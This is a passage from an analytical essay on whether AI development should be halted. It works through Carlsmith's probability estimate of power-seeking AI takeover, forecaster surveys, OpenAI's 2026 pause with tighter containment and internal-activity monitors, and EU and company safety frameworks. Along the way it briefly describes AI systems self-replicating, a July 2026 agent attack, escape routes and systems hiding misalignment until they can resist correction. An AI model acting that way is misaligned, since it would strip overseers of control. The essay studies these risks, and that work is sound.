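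The military agreement, if both sides keep it, would address the danger of a machine launching an attack without a person's approval, but it would do little about the AI advice that person receives beforehand. A commander with two minutes to accept or reject an AI system's recommendation would satisfy Bessent's requirement that a human be involved. For that involvement to be meaningful, the commander would need enough time and independent information to disagree.

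## How much evidence a halt requires

Two people can accept all the evidence on replication, persuasion and misbehavior and still disagree about whether to stop AI development. Both may agree that AI has copied itself between poorly defended machines and out-argued champion debaters, and that nobody has seen an AI system pursue a lasting political goal of its own. One thinks a scenario with untested steps is too weak a reason to halt an industry, while the other thinks it would be reckless to find out by experience whether those steps work. They disagree about how likely the whole scenario is and how much risk would justify a halt.

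### Multiplying the steps

If a catastrophe requires several steps, its probability is the chance of the first, multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Five steps at 50 percent each give a probability of about 3 percent. At 80 percent each they give about 33 percent, and at 90 percent about 59 percent.

A story can therefore be unlikely even when every part of it sounds plausible. Modest disagreements about each step also compound into a large disagreement about the overall risk. Someone who rates each of five steps at 80 percent ends up with a risk about ten times as high as someone who rates them at 50 percent.

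*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to estimate the risk of an AI takeover this way. Joseph Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that make plans and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. He gives six premises about the period up to 2070.

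| Premise | Estimate, if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
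| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent. His first two premises look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021, since AI already outperforms experts at some of these tasks and companies are spending heavily on agents. If both were certain and his other figures stayed the same, multiplying the probabilities would give about 10 percent.

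Evidence that AI can copy itself or persuade people bears mainly on the fifth premise, because Carlsmith treats social influence and cooperation between copies as ways for a system to gain power. The incidents of July 2026 bear more on the third and fourth premises. Amodei's botnet, with hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, would fall short even of the fourth premise's $1 trillion threshold. Carlsmith compares $1 trillion of damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and he sees a very big difference between that and people losing power altogether.

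He has limited confidence in his figures. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. He also worries that the argument describes "a very specific way things could go", and that most of the people he discusses it with are already concerned about AI.

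### Linked steps and other routes

People who multiply the probabilities of a series of steps often get an answer that is too low, because they use each step's chance as it looks today instead of its chance once the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI becomes extremely capable. If it does, each of five steps has a 90 percent chance of happening, and if it doesn't, each has a 10 percent chance. Each step then has a 50 percent chance overall. Multiplying those chances gives 3 percent, but the true chance of all five is about 30 percent, because the same advance makes every step likely. The correct calculation uses 50 percent for the first step, 82 percent for the second and about 90 percent for each of the rest.

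Carlsmith's estimates are conditional in this way, but he admits that it is hard to fully imagine a world in which the earlier premises have come true. He also notes that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to push the total down. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which uses claims closely related to his, includes the claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Adding that claim to the table at 90 percent would cut the result by a tenth, even if Carlsmith's other figures already allowed for it. Using fewer premises has the opposite fault, since it can hide necessary conditions.

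A catastrophe could also happen in ways that do not fit all six premises, so Carlsmith describes the product of their probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two to cover those scenarios. If three independent routes to catastrophe each have a 3 percent chance, the chance that at least one occurs is nearly 9 percent. With ten such routes, it is about 26 percent.

A rogue system might survive on stolen computers, in rented cloud accounts or inside the company that built it, and failing at one would not prevent it from trying another. But all three routes require a system that keeps pursuing an unintended goal after its task is over. If the chance of that is 10 percent, the chance that any of these routes succeeds cannot exceed 10 percent, however many are added. Only routes where people supply the goal, or where officials gradually hand over control, avoid this limit.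 Evidence about whether systems keep pursuing such goals should therefore change the overall estimate more than another demonstration that a system can copy itself.

### Estimates of catastrophe

Published estimates differ by more than a factor of 20, partly because they cover different outcomes and periods.

| Date | Who | Outcome | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2021 | Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | About 5% |
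| May 2022 | Carlsmith | The same | More than 10% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters in a tournament | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| 2022 | AI experts in the same tournament | The same | 3% (median) |
| 2023 | AI researchers in a survey | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of power, with no date | 5% (median) |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic | Human extinction caused by AI within a decade | 10% |
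| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | The same | More than 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament. Superforecasters are people with excellent records on questions that resolve within months or a few years, such as whether a government will fall. That record is a reason to listen to them, but they may not be as accurate about AI. In the same tournament, they gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it in July 2025. The experts' estimate was also too low, at 8.6 percent.

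In their survey of 2,778 people, Katja Grace and colleagues asked different respondents slightly different questions. The median estimate was 5 percent for extinction or a similar disaster from AI advances in general, but 10 percent for the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. The wording apparently changed the answers, which would not happen if the respondents were reporting a measurement.

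Weather forecasters can check whether it rained on about 30 percent of the days they gave a 30 percent chance of rain. Nobody can check an estimate of the risk of human extinction that way, because there are no past AI takeovers to count and survival would be consistent with almost any estimate. The numbers in the table are informed opinions. They are useful for comparing how worried people are, but averaging them does not produce a measurement of the risk.

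According to Veiga, the 2026 International AI Safety Report calls the likelihood, nature and timing of losing control of AI "unusually ambiguous". Veiga adds that there is no widely accepted estimate of when such a catastrophe might happen. Policymakers therefore have to act without a reliable estimate of how likely it is.

### Waiting for proof

Yudkowsky and Soares's point that engineers cannot learn from a final failure also applies to governments, which usually learn to regulate dangerous products from accidents. Advocates of a halt therefore argue that by the time there is proof, it may be too late to act.

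The argument is much weaker if smaller disasters are likely to come first, which Carlsmith thinks is plausible. He imagines AI systems that steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale before people contain them. Companies might then recall products, and governments might agree on bans that had seemed impossible. He points out that nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in nuclear power use in countries such as the United States.

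He also explains why such warnings might not help. AI might improve too quickly for anyone to learn from one failure before the next. A safe method might be so expensive that careful companies fell behind careless ones. Or a misaligned system might behave well long after its release, until it could resist correction. The July attack was a useful warning because it did little damage and investigators could read the agents' plans. By early December it had changed how some companies worked, but Congress had not passed a law in response.

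A halt would also do harm, some of it permanent. If AI would eventually cure diseases, people would die during the delay whom those cures could have saved. About 60 million people die each year. If AI research would eventually prevent one in twenty of these deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 3 million deaths. With roughly 8 billion people alive, the delay would have to reduce the risk of everyone dying by about 0.04 percentage points to save as many lives on average.

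By this crude calculation, even a small reduction in risk would justify a year's delay. But the calculation depends on how much risk the delay removes, and the estimates in the table are of the total risk. The delay might remove no risk if researchers learned nothing in that year, and it might add some if only the most careful companies stopped.

Rivals' behavior matters because, without some way to check compliance, a country that stopped would bear the full burden of its halt and could not be sure that anyone else had stopped. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway are leading a push for an international AI safety monitor, joined by 20 other countries and supported by the European Union. The United States opposes international regulation.

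Multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss is also not enough to justify a halt. If any chance of extinction above zero outweighed every other consideration, governments would have to ban anything that someone could plausibly link to extinction. The same reasoning would also count against a halt, because advanced AI might have prevented a deadly pandemic. Irreversible harm justifies acting on less evidence, but people still need some reason to think that the danger is more than barely possible and that the action would reduce it.

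A halt could also set a standard that no evidence could meet. If governments forbid superintelligence until scientists show it is safe, scientists can't test the system itself and have to rely on theory and weaker systems. If people then treat bad behavior in weaker systems as confirming the danger, and good behavior as possible concealment, no test result could justify ending the halt. Concealment is a reasonable concern, but it can't be used to dismiss every good result. Skeptics can make the same mistake by accepting nothing short of a catastrophe as evidence of danger.

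Both sides could say in advance which results would change their minds. Supporters of a halt might agree to relax it if auditors could reliably find hidden goals that other researchers had planted in models. Skeptics might agree to a halt if an agent, without being told to, copied itself past defenders who were trying to stop it.

### What extra time would buy

A pause reduces risk only if people use it well. OpenAI provided a small example of a pause in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18.

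The company spent much of the time on security. It strengthened the barriers around programs that run code written by a model, and removed shared services that an agent might use to escape. It also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now examine a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

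This is good evidence that a short pause can lead to better containment, which is largely a matter of engineering. It is weaker evidence about alignment, because OpenAI applied its existing alignment techniques at more stages of training but did not report solving the underlying problem. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model was the company's first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI released it two days later with stronger safeguards.

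Amodei would use the extra year or two mainly for research on current models, whose faults he thinks can teach developers how to build safer ones. He also wants time for public debate about how society should use AI. Governments could use the time to hire staff. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice recommended 100 people for the AI safety unit of the European Commission's AI Office.

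Some of these tasks have a clear end, such as isolating a company's test systems or filling a regulator's vacancies. But nobody knows how long it would take to learn how to align a superintelligence, or whether research on today's models will be enough. A pause of fixed length therefore suits security and staffing better than it suits alignment. People who think alignment is the main problem have reason to want a halt that lasts until researchers reach a result, but they then need to say what result would be enough.

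### How official and company rules treat the claims

Regulators and companies already have to make decisions on incomplete evidence. Developers of the most advanced models can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to comply with its binding AI law, the AI Act. Companies that sign the code must assess four specified risks, including loss of control and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and the code lists self-replication among the possible causes. Harmful manipulation covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". The code therefore covers spreading and mass manipulation, but covers steering nations only where it involves manipulating officials.

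The code adopts the precautionary principle, under which a lack of complete scientific evidence is not a reason to ignore a serious risk. A company may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, after allowing a safety margin for errors such as tests that underestimate what the model can do. The company doesn't have to prove that the model is safe, but it must tell the AI Office under what foreseeable conditions its justification would no longer hold.

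Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version of April 17, 2026) has a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. An experiment showing only that a model changes opinions would not be enough. The company calls the threshold "exploratory" because research on the subject is new. It recommends only moderately strict protection for the weights of such a model, because it expects the harm to develop relatively slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

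The same framework has no separate threshold for self-replication, but it has one for stealth and awareness of surroundings. A model reaches that threshold when Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. This puts the burden of proof on those who think the model is safe. Crossing the threshold leads to regular risk assessments and, if necessary, more monitoring, so a company can accept that burden without agreeing to a halt.

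OpenAI has moved the other way on two of the claims. Its first framework (2023) tracked persuasion and model autonomy along with hacking and weapons. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion and left it to other policies, such as limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Self-replication became a research category. To be tracked, a danger now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say which of these conditions persuasion failed to meet, but gradual changes in public opinion fit the last one poorly.

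According to Fortune (2025), some experts welcomed the new framework's clearer categories, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, had concerns. The framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The company promises to announce any change and to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even so, OpenAI could lower its own standard in response to a competitor's carelessness.

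OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but it still judged Astra against the 2025 version in September. The safety announcements listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page from October 7 to November 9 include new rules for its models' behavior but no new framework.

In all these systems, companies make many of the important judgments themselves. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the company's reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Martino Lena (2026) makes a similar complaint about European enforcement in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Developers still partly decide what counts as safe, which test is conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose that these are decisions. Martino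 Lena proposes a public list of such choices, which would let outsiders compare companies without forcing the companies to choose alike.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. It can demand documents, run its own tests and request corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.
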